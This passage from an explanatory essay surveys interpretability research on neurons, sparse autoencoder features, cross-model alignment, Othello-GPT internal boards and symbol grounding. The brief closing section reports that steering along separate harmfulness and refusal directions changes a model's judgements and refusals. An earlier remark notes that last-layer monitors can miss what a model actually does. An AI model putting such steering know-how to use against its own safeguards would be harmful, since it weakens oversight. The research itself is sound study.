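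With tens of thousands of candidates, some will correlate fairly well by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search using random weighted mixtures of each layer's neurons in place of the neurons themselves:

excess correlation = average best match among neurons − average best match among mixtures

If a fire neuron's best matches averaged 0.8 and the best mixtures averaged 0.2, the excess would be 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron *universal* if its excess was above 0.5, though they admit that this threshold is arbitrary.

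Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2, or about 1.3%, qualified as universal. The share was about the same in Pythia-160m, a small model, and 4.2% in the small GPT-2. Universal neurons usually had a clear interpretation. One was active when the previous token contained a comma, and another in medical text. They were mostly inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect of neurons that each respond to one feature. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that removing universal neurons significantly worsens a model's predictions.

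These were favourable conditions, because all five versions had the same design and training data. Even so, an engineer who found a fire neuron in one version would probably find no single neuron like it in the others. The figure may not hold for every kind of network. GPT-2 is an early model, and recent designs seem to have many more readable neurons. For image models, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) cites the discovery of "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same patterns across a range of separately trained networks.

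### Extracted features that depend on the random start

A sparse autoencoder also begins with random weights, so two of them can produce different dictionaries for the same network. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this difference in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160m, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. Each dictionary had about 32,000 entries.

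The usual measure of similarity between two directions is the *cosine*, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Pairing each entry with its nearest counterpart can give two entries the same partner. Paulo and Belrose instead used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The table gives invented cosines for two entries from each dictionary.

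| | Second dictionary: entry X | Second dictionary: entry Y |
|---|---|---|
| First dictionary: "fire" | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| First dictionary: "candle" | 0.85 | 0.20 |

Both "fire" and "candle" are closest to X. Pairing "fire" with X and "candle" with Y gives a total of 1.10, while pairing "fire" with Y and "candle" with X gives 1.65, so the algorithm chooses the second pairing.

Each feature has one direction that the autoencoder uses to detect it and another that it adds when rebuilding the network's activity. Paulo and Belrose matched the features twice, once by each direction. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this rule, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. For a larger dictionary of 131,000 entries, trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they compared nine autoencoders, about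 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some features without counterparts were easy to interpret. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary activated on short groups of characters inside longer words, often in other languages, and the cosine similarity between the two features was only about 0.1.

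The low overlap is strong evidence that a single dictionary is not a complete list of the categories a network uses. An engineer who searched one dictionary and found no feature for gas leaks could not conclude that the network had no unit for them. The low overlap is not evidence against the network's connection to fire or anything else, because the network was the same throughout.

Later work makes the instability look less arbitrary. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature in one autoencoder had a close match in the other 95. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. The stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction of the network's activity. The unstable ones tended to respond to spelling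 and punctuation, and the word "substring" occurred in 39% of their automatically generated descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different runs occupied much the same region of the network's space of possible activity. The runs may have divided that region along different directions, just as two people can locate every point on a sheet of graph paper using different axes, one pair horizontal and vertical, the other diagonal. To test this explanation, the researchers built artificial data from 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run but divided the plane differently each time. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, but not that it produces all of them in real models.

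Longer training reduced the share of unstable features, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. An older type of autoencoder had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the network's activity less accurately.

The stable features nearly disappeared in a GPT-2 with random weights. Checking whether features reappear across runs therefore helps distinguish a trained network from a random one, which Heap and colleagues found readability scores fail to do. A fire feature that reappears in nearly every run is much better evidence that the network represents fire than a feature with a convincing label.

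Barez and colleagues likewise report that frequent, clear features tend to be stable, while rare or context-specific ones vary widely. A monitor that relies on these features should therefore work better for fire in general than for an unusual danger.

The amount of training data also affects which features an autoencoder learns. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. In one set of tests on the model Gemma-2-2B, the share of closely matched features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. The autoencoders trained on smaller samples already reconstructed the model's activations nearly as well, so accurate reconstruction does not show that the features are the same. Two features can also be each other's best available match and still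 differ. In another test, the algorithm paired a feature for words about cancer and disease with one for mathematical expressions and code.

### A caption and a photograph of the same fire

A text model and an image model have no inputs in common, so researchers compare them through photographs with captions. Huh and colleagues collected 1,024 such pairs from Wikipedia. Suppose one is a campfire. The researchers find the ten photographs whose vectors are nearest to the campfire's in the image model, and the ten captions nearest to its caption in the text model. If two of the ten pairs are the same, the campfire scores 0.2:

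score = (number of neighbours in common) / 10

The average over all the pairs measures the two models' *alignment*, or how similarly they arrange the same things. Huh and colleagues found that better language models aligned better with image models. They proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of the things outside. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world.

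Their explanation is that few representations are good enough for many tasks at once, that larger networks are more likely to find them, and that training favours simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. It uses a quantity called pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

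If fire occurs in 10% of scenes, smoke in 10% and both together in 5%, they coincide five times as often as chance would predict, and their PMI is log 5. Certain methods train a network to distinguish pairs that occurred close together from random pairs, and produce vectors whose inner products match these PMI values up to a constant. If every event has exactly one photograph and one description, photographs of fire and smoke coincide exactly as often as descriptions of them, so a network trained this way on the photographs and another trained on the descriptions will end up with the same geometry. Huh and colleagues infer that a language model would gain "some notion of grounding in the visual domain" without training on images.

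The real world does not satisfy the assumption. A photograph of a campfire fits thousands of captions, and Huh and colleagues themselves give "I believe in the freedom of speech" as an example of a sentence that no photograph corresponds to. Their highest alignment score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open whether the shortfall was noise or a real difference.

### Chance matches and coarse matches

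Larger models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to how they represent the world. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two. When vectors get longer and the number of examples stays fixed, some common similarity measures rise even for unrelated data. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, so they are more likely to get a high score by chance.

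The remedy was to shuffle the captions, so that the campfire might go with a caption about a bridge, and recompute the best score many times. This gives a threshold that unrelated models would rarely exceed:

calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (maximum score − threshold)

with anything below the threshold counting as zero. For a popular measure that compares whole arrangements, calibration cut the correlation between alignment and a language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the measure based on nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks increasingly share neighbourhoods but not distances. Two models may both place a campfire near a bonfire without placing them equally far apart.

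Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even the shared neighbourhoods are coarse. A set of only 1,024 photographs may include just a few other fires, so these will be the nearest neighbours in both models because nothing closer is available. When the researchers ran the same queries on much larger collections, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 with 1,024 examples to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of image models, and pairs of text models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections, so size alone doesn't explain the drop. The text-image score held steady only when the researchers increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the size of the collection.

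Among millions of pictures, an image model can find a campfire photographed from the same angle, while a text model finds a caption about the same campsite, so two reasonable choices don't match. Longer captions improved the match only up to about 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also found that language models with higher scores on tests of reasoning and general knowledge no longer aligned better with images, though the trend partly continued for tests closer to text prediction.

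The strongest recent evidence for convergence comes from changing how models learn. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) studies joint-embedding predictive architectures, which learn from pairs of related observations. The paper proves that such models, trained separately on different kinds of data, learn the same representation up to a single rotation if both observations in each pair are of the same scene. For example, a pair could be two descriptions of the same fire. Next-token prediction instead pairs parts of one document, which may describe different scenes.

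In experiments, training on pairs from one scene needed 42 times fewer samples than next-token prediction to reach the same alignment. A text model with 109 million parameters aligned with image models better than every language model tested, including ones with 72 billion. This fits the finding that ordinary language models level off, and suggests that the training pairs are a large part of the reason. The results suggest that convergence can be achieved by design, but they do not show that today's chatbots have converged.

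### Similar geometry without similar units

Even if two networks were perfectly aligned, their neurons might not match. The table shows the activity of two invented networks with two neurons each. The second network has the same arrangement as the first, rotated by 45 degrees.

| Scene | Network 1, neuron A | Network 1, neuron B | Network 2, neuron A | Network 2, neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campfire | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
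| Lake | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Campfire by a lake | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

The distances between the scenes are the same in both networks, so any measure based on distances or neighbours would give a perfect score. In the first network, neuron A is a fire neuron and neuron B is a water neuron. In the second, neuron B is active for all three scenes, and neuron A is zero when fire and water occur together. The second network still contains a fire *direction*, 0.71A + 0.71B, which is 1 whenever there is a fire and 0 for the lake alone. But an engineer who copied the label "fire" from neuron A in the first network to neuron A in the second would miss the campfire by the lake.

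Rotation also affects how easily a sparse autoencoder can find the units. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) points out that alignment measures often disregard rotation, shifting and scaling, whereas dictionary methods assume that the representation is sparse. If the shared structure is sparse, two dictionaries might recover corresponding features despite the rotation, but high alignment alone does not show that they will.

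If two networks match only in which inputs lie close together, a direction found in one may not carry over to the other, because there may be no single rotation that turns one network's arrangement of inputs into the other's. Alignment can therefore make it plausible that a second network distinguishes fire from water, but engineers still have to find and test the unit that does so.

### Does alignment connect words to things?

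Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, review the evidence for shared geometry and offer it as a possible solution to the symbol grounding problem. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, they hold that a text model is connected to the world through the people who wrote the text. Fire and smoke occur together, so people write about them together, and the two words end up close together in a text model. Because they occur together, fire and smoke also appear together in photographs. In their view, a model's words have meaning because the words' patterns of co-occurrence have the right causes in the world.

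Some studies match words to pictures without any examples of which belong together. In one, a program matched a text model's categories to an image model's by comparing only how the categories relate to one another within each model. It achieved up to 100% accuracy on a set of ten categories, and 51% in a more practical test where guessing would score 10%. Such results are hard to explain unless text preserves some of the structure of the visible world.

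Ramidi and Scharp reject the Platonic reading of these results, and one of their examples is dragons. The word "dragon" has almost the same place among English words as its Portuguese counterpart does among Portuguese words, and pictures of dragons lie near pictures of snakes and monsters. The arrangements match even though dragons don't exist. This is a good argument against treating alignment as contact with fundamental reality. It also raises a problem for their own proposal, because if "dragon" can align as well as "fire" does, alignment cannot be what connects "fire" to fires.

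Anders Søgaard similarly proposed that an AI system could ground its words by learning a map from a text model's vectors to an image model's. In *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*, the philosopher Sven Eichholtz responds with the general objection that a matching geometry is only a structural resemblance, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for one thing to represent another.

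The networks in the earlier Twin Earth example would have identical geometry, yet if Putnam is right, their water units stand for different liquids, so similar geometry isn't sufficient for units to stand for the same thing. It isn't necessary either, because two systems could organise their categories quite differently and both reliably recognise fire.

Eichholtz also argues that the suggested ways of aligning the two spaces introduce "semantic contamination". A likely example is a researcher who starts by pairing the word "fire" with photographs of fires, and so supplies the link the system was supposed to find. This objection is weaker against methods that use no pairs. Eichholtz's last objection is that an aligned system would lack the right history to make its vectors about their objects. Coelho Mollo and Millière would agree that history is needed, but they think training can provide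 it.

Ramidi and Scharp can reply that they require the patterns to have the right causes as well as the resemblance. That seems the better form of their view, but then the causes ground the patterns, and the alignment is evidence that those causes left a trace in the network. The same applies to their answer to a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus learns to imitate islanders' messages by listening to an underwater cable. Ramidi and Scharp suggest that an octopus with a camera could work out how the islanders' words correspond to its pictures. If so, the camera would link the pictures to coconuts, and the alignment would extend that link to the word "coconut".

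Alignment also doesn't solve the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on how representations vary together cannot determine what those representations are about. If two networks each had a unit for "fire or sunset", the units could match perfectly, and it would still be wrong to label either one "fire". The paper recommends looking at how a system uses a representation in its tasks.

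### Do the categories match people's?

Two networks could also match each other and still divide up the world differently from people. One way to check is to show people and networks three objects and ask which is the odd one out. For a candle, a lamp and a bucket, most people would presumably choose the bucket. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study in which Du and colleagues used 4.7 million such judgments about 1,854 objects, some from people and some from two AI models, to work out which properties each group relied on. The models relied on properties that were easy to interpret, such as being related to animals, and that strongly resembled the ones people relied on.

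The Glasgow and Lancaster norms are two large collections of human ratings of words, on scales such as how pleasant the thing is or how strongly people experience it by sight, touch or smell. Xu and colleagues compared language models with both collections in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) summarises the result as strong alignment on dimensions that don't involve the senses or movement, and weaker alignment on those that do.

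Fire should rate high for sight and touch, because of its light and heat, and perhaps for smell and hearing. Water should rate high for sight, touch and taste, and for the movements of drinking and washing. Danger should rate low for most senses, because it has no characteristic look or smell, but high for unpleasantness and emotional intensity. If the pattern Xu and colleagues found applies to these words, models should match people's ratings of how frightening danger is more closely than their ratings of how fire feels on the skin.

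Chlapanis and colleagues found a less favourable result for abstract words when they let models answer freely. They asked 21 language models for four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". Another model sorted the answers into four groups: the senses and movement, emotions and other internal states, social matters, and mere word associations. For each group, the researchers correlated how often models gave such answers with how often people did across the 293 words, then averaged the four correlations.

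The best model's answers had a correlation of 0.38 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. A second experiment, with 235 abstract words and different answer categories, gave 0.37 compared with 0.92. Larger models did no better. The models resembled one another much more than they resembled people, and they gave more word associations and fewer answers about emotions than people did. For "danger", a person might mention a racing heart, while a model might offer "risk" or "hazard". The automatic sorting of answers is unlikely to explain the gap, because replacing it with human sorting for three leading models changed the average correlation by only about 0.01.

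The models did far better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them for ratings. In a test based on 751 nouns and 14 dimensions, the best model's correlation with human ratings was within about 0.1 of the correlation between people, and larger models did better. So models can judge how strongly a word relates to the senses or emotions, but when answering freely, they don't use this knowledge the way people do.

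Neither result settles whether the models' states are grounded. A model could learn from text that people find fire hot, and a creature with unfamiliar senses might be in direct contact with fire but rate it very differently from a person. Human ratings are more useful for checking the labels people give those states. If a model's category for danger consists mostly of word associations, labeling it "danger" may lead an engineer to expect too much of it.

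Chlapanis and colleagues then searched two Gemma 3 models for extracted features connected with these dimensions. They found some whose activity correlated with human ratings for dimensions such as "sensorimotor" and "social". Steering a model along such a feature made it produce more properties of the corresponding kind, so the features also affected its answers. But a feature for how much a word involves the senses should be active for fire, water and thousands of other things, so it would help to separate fire from justice but not from water.

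## Controlled experiments: known worlds and direct changes to units

A photograph of a campfire differs from a photograph of a lake in many ways, so a unit that responds differently to the two could be tracking any of those differences. Researchers can remove much of this doubt by training a network on a small artificial world in which they know every fact. They can also change a unit's value directly and see whether the network behaves differently, and the most informative experiments combine both methods.

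### Networks that learned to name shapes

The earliest of these experiments tested Harnad's proposal that a network could connect names to what it senses. In the 1990s, Harnad, Hanson and Lubin trained small networks to sort lines as short, middle or long, work described in *Symbol Grounding and the Symbolic Theft Hypothesis* (Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad, 2002). The networks received each line as eight numbers. In one version, a line of length 4 was 11110000. The networks first learned only to copy their input, which let the researchers measure how far apart the lines were in the middle layer before any sorting. Learning the categories then moved lines of the same category closer together and lines of different categories further apart. Psychologists call this effect *categorical perception*, and people show it with speech sounds and colours.

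In *From Robotic Toil to Symbolic Theft* (2000), the same three authors tested whether a name learned through the senses could ground a new name, as in Harnad's zebra example. Ten networks received pictures of circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles in various sizes and positions. They first learned to respond to each picture with the largest example of its shape, and then to give the shape's name as well. In the last stage, they received pairs of names without pictures and learned to repeat both names. "Symmetric" was paired with "circle" and "square", and "asymmetric" with "ellipse" and "rectangle".

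Cangelosi and colleagues then tested the networks on pictures alone. The networks gave the right shape name 97% of the time and chose correctly between "symmetric" and "asymmetric" 92% of the time, although neither of those two words had accompanied a picture before. Networks trained without the shape names scored only 15% and 63% on the same two tasks.

Judging by the 63%, the new category seems to have been partly easy. Circles already lay closer to squares than to ellipses in the middle layer before the networks learned any names, a head start the paper acknowledges. The category "danger" would be a harder test, because a cliff edge and a bowl of peanuts have no such initial resemblance.

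### One token for the horse and another for "horse"

In those experiments, people chose the categories and corrected the errors. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2026), Wu, Ma and colleagues asked whether a network that learns only to predict the next token could develop a link between words and things.

In one study, networks learned from transcripts of conversations with young children, in which transcribers had also noted what was happening, as in "takes book from mother". Every word had two unrelated tokens, one for its use in these notes and one for its use in speech. The network could therefore learn only from the transcripts that "horse" in a note and "horse" in speech belong together.

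Wu and colleagues tested 100 nouns that young children commonly learn. For each noun, they wrote ten contexts that combined a scene note with an unfinished utterance. In one, the child has painted a picture of a horse and says "my favorite animal is the". They measured the probability that the network gave the spoken word "horse", then replaced the horse in the note with each of the other 99 nouns and measured it again. None of these contexts had appeared in training.

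They called the difference the *grounding information gain*. For a noun v, it is

G(v) = average of [log P(spoken v | scene with v) − log P(spoken v | scene with u)]

where the average covers the ten contexts and every other noun u. Suppose a network gives the spoken word "candle" a probability of 0.20 after a scene with a candle and 0.01 after the same scene with a toy instead. The gain for that pair is log 20, or about 3.0 in natural logarithms. A gain of zero would mean that the scene made no difference.

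The gain grew steadily during training in transformers and in Mamba-2, a state-space model. It stayed small in LSTMs, an older design that reads text in order and compresses it into a fixed-size memory. Wu and colleagues attribute this to LSTMs having no way to look up an earlier item by its content.

They also checked whether the networks had just learned which tokens tend to occur near each other. Early in training, the number of text chunks containing both of a noun's tokens predicted its gain fairly well. In transformers and Mamba-2, this relation later weakened while the gain kept growing. The link must still have come from co-occurrence, since the transcripts contained no other clue, but simple counts no longer explained which nouns had the strongest links.

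### The heads that carry the link

Transformers contain *attention heads*, components that let the vector at one position in a text use information from the vectors at earlier positions. Wu and colleagues measured how much each connection between positions contributed to predicting the spoken word. In a 12-layer transformer, the contribution from the scene token peaked in layers 7 to 9.

They then looked for two kinds of head. *Gather* heads collect information at the scene token, and *aggregate* heads carry it from there to the position where the network predicts the spoken word. A head counted as either kind if at least 30% of its measured influence followed the relevant path. To test whether these heads mattered, the researchers set their outputs to zero and compared the result with zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table gives the network's average *surprisal*, −log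 P, for the correct word, where higher values mean worse predictions.

| Heads set to zero | Average number | No heads zeroed | Random heads zeroed | Identified heads zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather heads, scene notes | 5.8 | 4.77 | 4.79 | 4.69 |
| Aggregate heads, scene notes | 6.7 | 4.77 | 4.76 | 5.62 |
| Aggregate heads, images | 34.2 | 7.69 | 8.11 | 8.96 |

Zeroing about seven aggregate heads roughly halved the typical probability of the correct word, while zeroing random heads had no effect. Zeroing gather heads made no difference here, perhaps because the scene token alone was enough to identify the word.

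The last row comes from a version that used photographs instead of scene notes. A separate network, trained only on images, turned each photograph into vectors for its patches, and the language model learned from dialogues about the photographs. For the mismatched condition, an image generator repainted the part of the picture that contained the object. Matching pictures still helped, though less than matching notes had. The heads carrying the link were again mostly in the middle layers, but they were identified by a different criterion, which required 70% of a head's image-to-text influence to come from the object's part of the picture. Zeroing random heads also had more effect in this version, raising surprisal about a third as much as zeroing the identified heads did.

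Wu and colleagues found heads with similar patterns in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a full-scale model that handles pictures and text, but did not test systematically whether zeroing them has the same effect.

### Does a scene token count as the world?

In the version with notes, a transcriber recognised each horse and typed the word, so every horse produced the same token and the network never had to tell a horse from a mule. Harnad would object that the input was still text. Wu and colleagues themselves say that one can view this version as a study of *symbol binding*, meaning how symbols become connected to one another, and that description seems right. The experiment shows that prediction alone can lead a network to connect two arbitrary symbols, but one of them was connected to horses only through the transcriber.

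The photographs are stronger evidence of grounding, because pictures of two different horses produce different numbers and the network that processed them had never received any words. But the researchers kept that network fixed, so learning about horses from dialogue could not change how it represented them. Training also rewarded the language model only for predicting what people wrote about the pictures, so it is unclear whether the model meets Coelho Mollo and Millière's selection condition.

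Neither version identifies a unit for horses. An aggregate head carries information from an object's position to the position where the network has to produce its name, and the same head may do this for many objects. It is more like a connection between a unit and its readout. An engineer who wanted to know whether the network had registered a fire would still have to find the unit that the head reads from.

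### What an intervention adds to correlation

Zeroing the heads was an *intervention*, which can show whether a unit causes a network's output. Correlations alone can't show this. Suppose a unit U is active whenever there is a fire, and a network sounds an alarm whenever U is active. The fire might activate U, which sets off the alarm. Or the fire might activate both U and another unit V, and only V sets off the alarm. Recordings of the units' activity during ordinary scenes would look the same in both cases, and a probe would detect fire from U equally well.

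Setting U to its active value in a scene without fire distinguishes the two cases. The alarm sounds in the first case but not in the second, where U has no effect on it. Statisticians write the probability of an alarm when U is observed to be active as P(alarm | U = 1), and the probability after someone sets U to that value as P(alarm | do(U = 1)). In the second case, P(alarm | U = 1) is 1, but P(alarm | do(U = 1)) is only the share of scenes that contain a fire.

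Researchers can remove a unit's contribution, as Wu and colleagues did. They can also replace part of the network's activity on one input with its activity on another, which is called *patching*, or add a chosen direction to the activity, which is called *steering*. The direction is often the average difference in activity between inputs that have some property and inputs that lack it.

These methods all test how a unit affects the output, but not how the world affects the unit. Testing the latter requires changing the world, which is easy when the world is a board game.

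### The board behind the moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 tiles. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly give each disc's current colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million random but legal games. Each game was only a list of tile names such as E3, with no information about the board or the rules. After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% in a version trained without the games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible.

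Small neural-network probes identified each tile as black, white or empty from the network's activity, with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on a network with random weights. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%.

The researchers then adjusted the network's vectors until the probe's output changed for one tile, for instance from a white disc at E6 to a black one, and let the network finish its computation. If the network was using this internal board, its predictions should match the moves that would be legal after the change. They did, with an average of only 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment.

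In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could produce the altered board, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the stronger result because no game in training could have contained those positions.

### Black, white, mine and yours

The poor results from linear probes depended on the labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, found that Othello-GPT represents discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. With those labels, linear probes worked well, and adding a direction to the network's activity was enough to control its moves.

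The same black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's. Someone who had labelled a unit "E6 is black" would have seen its value change from one move to the next and might have dismissed a consistent unit as unreliable because the label was wrong. A danger unit could cause the same confusion, since whether peanuts are dangerous depends on who eats them.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested the result against a stricter baseline, namely how much of the board one could work out by assuming that discs never change colour. It scores a probe by how much of the remaining room it recovers:

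share recovered = (probe accuracy − baseline) / (best possible accuracy − baseline)

With the relative labels, a linear probe was 99% accurate. Assuming that discs never change colour already gets most tiles right, so that accuracy alone is weak evidence that the network tracks flips. But the probe also closed 92% of the gap between this baseline and perfect accuracy. The gap comes from flipped discs, so this is good evidence that the network works out most of the flips.

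### How general are internal boards?

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report that the models learned similar features of the board despite their different designs, and that matching these features to the real layout without labelled examples was up to 99% accurate.

A network may still represent less of the board than an accurate probe suggests. Two different Othello positions can allow exactly the same moves, and a network that only has to predict legal moves gains nothing by distinguishing them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) took a model that had learned to predict moves and fine-tuned it to output the whole board. The model often recovered only enough of the board to work out the legal moves. Similarly, a network trained only to decide when to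 evacuate a building might treat a fire and a gas leak as the same thing.

Results from chess are less encouraging. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models, and those with the most training data chose legal moves more than 99.7% of the time on ordinary test games. The models then played against an opponent that chose the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. It succeeded in at least 97% of games against every model trained on random games. Against one model trained on 16 million human games, it succeeded in about 39% of games, but this rose to 86% when the games began with 60 random moves.

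Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether the models used the boards that probes could read from them. They played the models against an opponent that chose moves to make the probe's reading as inaccurate as possible. When this led models with plenty of training data to make illegal moves, fewer than a fifth of those moves would have been legal on the board that the probe read. The rest were illegal on that board too. The researchers concluded that these boards play no causal role in most of the models.

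That conclusion may be too strong. Their probes read only the last layer, where a network has nearly finished choosing its move, and they compared errors and gradients instead of editing the board. Li and colleagues made their edits from the middle layers onwards. A chess model could use a board in its middle layers and still carry an unused copy to the last layer. Either way, a monitor that read the last layer would have shown an accurate board while the model made an illegal move.

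### Scrambled moves and rotated colours

If a network represents a board and not just the names of moves, changing the names should leave its representation of the board intact. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained a single network on ordinary Othello and on Iago, the same game with the move names shuffled. The directions that encoded the board in the two games looked unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03. Rotating one set to best match the other at each layer raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 when the same procedure was applied to random directions. When the researchers applied a single rotation to the network's activity partway through an ordinary game, at any layer except the last, the network predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly.

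The network had therefore learned to encode the same board arrangement in two ways. It handled both games equally well, but a probe trained on the ordinary game would have been useless for Iago without the rotation. A rotation like the 45-degree one between the two networks in the earlier example can also occur within a single network.

Chawla and colleagues also trained networks on games with different rules, including DelFlank, a variant in which trapped discs disappear. The directions for the DelFlank board were only moderately similar to those for ordinary Othello, but steering with either set changed the moves in DelFlank about equally well. Reading the board was less reliable. A probe that worked well on typical DelFlank games was only about 67% accurate on openings that were legal in both games, while the probe for ordinary Othello was about 99% accurate on the same openings. Such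 openings are so rare in DelFlank that the network, in effect, processed them as ordinary Othello. A unit can therefore pass a large test on typical cases and fail only on the ambiguous ones.

Researchers have run similar tests on language models using ordinary words. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, showed models what "left" means in a grid drawn with text characters, then asked them about related words such as "right". The smaller models struggled, but the largest, GPT-3, generalised to some words it had not been shown. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that GPT-3 could do this even when the researchers rotated the grid.

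The colour version paired names with codes for amounts of red, green and blue, such as [255, 165, 0] for orange. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes how the researchers gave the model examples from one part of the spectrum and asked it to name codes from another. In the rotated condition, they changed all the codes by a rule that preserved the relations between colours. The right name was among the model's three best guesses 36% of the time, whether or not the codes were rotated. The paper argues that memorised pairs could hardly explain this, because the rotated pairs were unlikely to be in the training data.

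The equal scores also suggest a limit to what the model knew. If it had known which code belongs to which colour, it should have done better with the real codes than with the rotated ones. It seems instead to have known how the colours relate to one another and used the examples to match codes to colours. This is evidence that it learned structure from text, but the connection between "orange" and orange things still depends on whoever supplies the examples, which were also text.

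Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, found similar structure without giving the models examples. They compared how text-trained models represent colour words with a colour space designed so that its distances match the differences people perceive. The two corresponded significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones, so text may convey warm colours somewhat better.

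### Changing one part of a statement

A network that represents fire and a door must also represent which one is behind the other. Harnad thought a category detector would remain inert until the category's name could combine with other names into statements. Recent interventions test whether a network's internal activity has parts that combine in this way.

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes such activity with an equation. It treats a sentence or list as a set of *fillers*, such as words, each in a *role*, such as subject or object. If each filler has a vector **f** and each role a vector **r**, then

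activity ≈ W(**f**₁ ⊗ **r**₁ + **f**₂ ⊗ **r**₂ + …) + **b**

Here ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, W is a table of weights, and **b** is a constant. Because the parts simply add up, someone can change one of them by subtraction and addition. For a list of letters,

activity(Q, M, Z) − part(Z in third place) + part(U in third place) ≈ activity(Q, M, U)

The edit changes every number in the vector, so no single neuron has to stand for "Z in third place". The edit comes from the equation, whereas patching and ordinary steering use the network's activity on other examples.

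The researchers fitted the equation to GPT-OSS, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. When they replaced the model's own vectors for the input with those from the equation, its average accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points on any task. They then tried 31 kinds of edit, which changed the answer as intended 90.3% of the time on average. In one, they changed the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, which should have changed the answer from −14 to −34. In another, they moved "polite" from the tourists to the economists in "The economists stopped the polite tourists." Edits of that kind worked 98% of the time.

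To test whether the equation had just stored each combination separately, the researchers left certain combinations out when fitting it, such as the letter C in third place. In almost every model and task, the equation still did better than chance on the missing combinations. The main exception in GPT-OSS was arithmetic.

This is good evidence that networks contain more than unconnected detectors, at least for these tasks. However, the researchers had to propose the roles in advance, and the success of one set does not show that a simpler set would fail. The edits also don't test the link to the world, since they work on arbitrary letters. Roles matter most for danger, where "the wolf is watching the child" and "the child is watching the wolf" contain the same words but describe different risks.

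### Harmfulness and refusal

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, so a unit that tracks harmfulness and a unit that prepares a refusal will usually be active together. It would be hard to tell them apart using only correlations on ordinary requests.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found that models had one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction could lead a model to judge a harmless request harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgement of the request.

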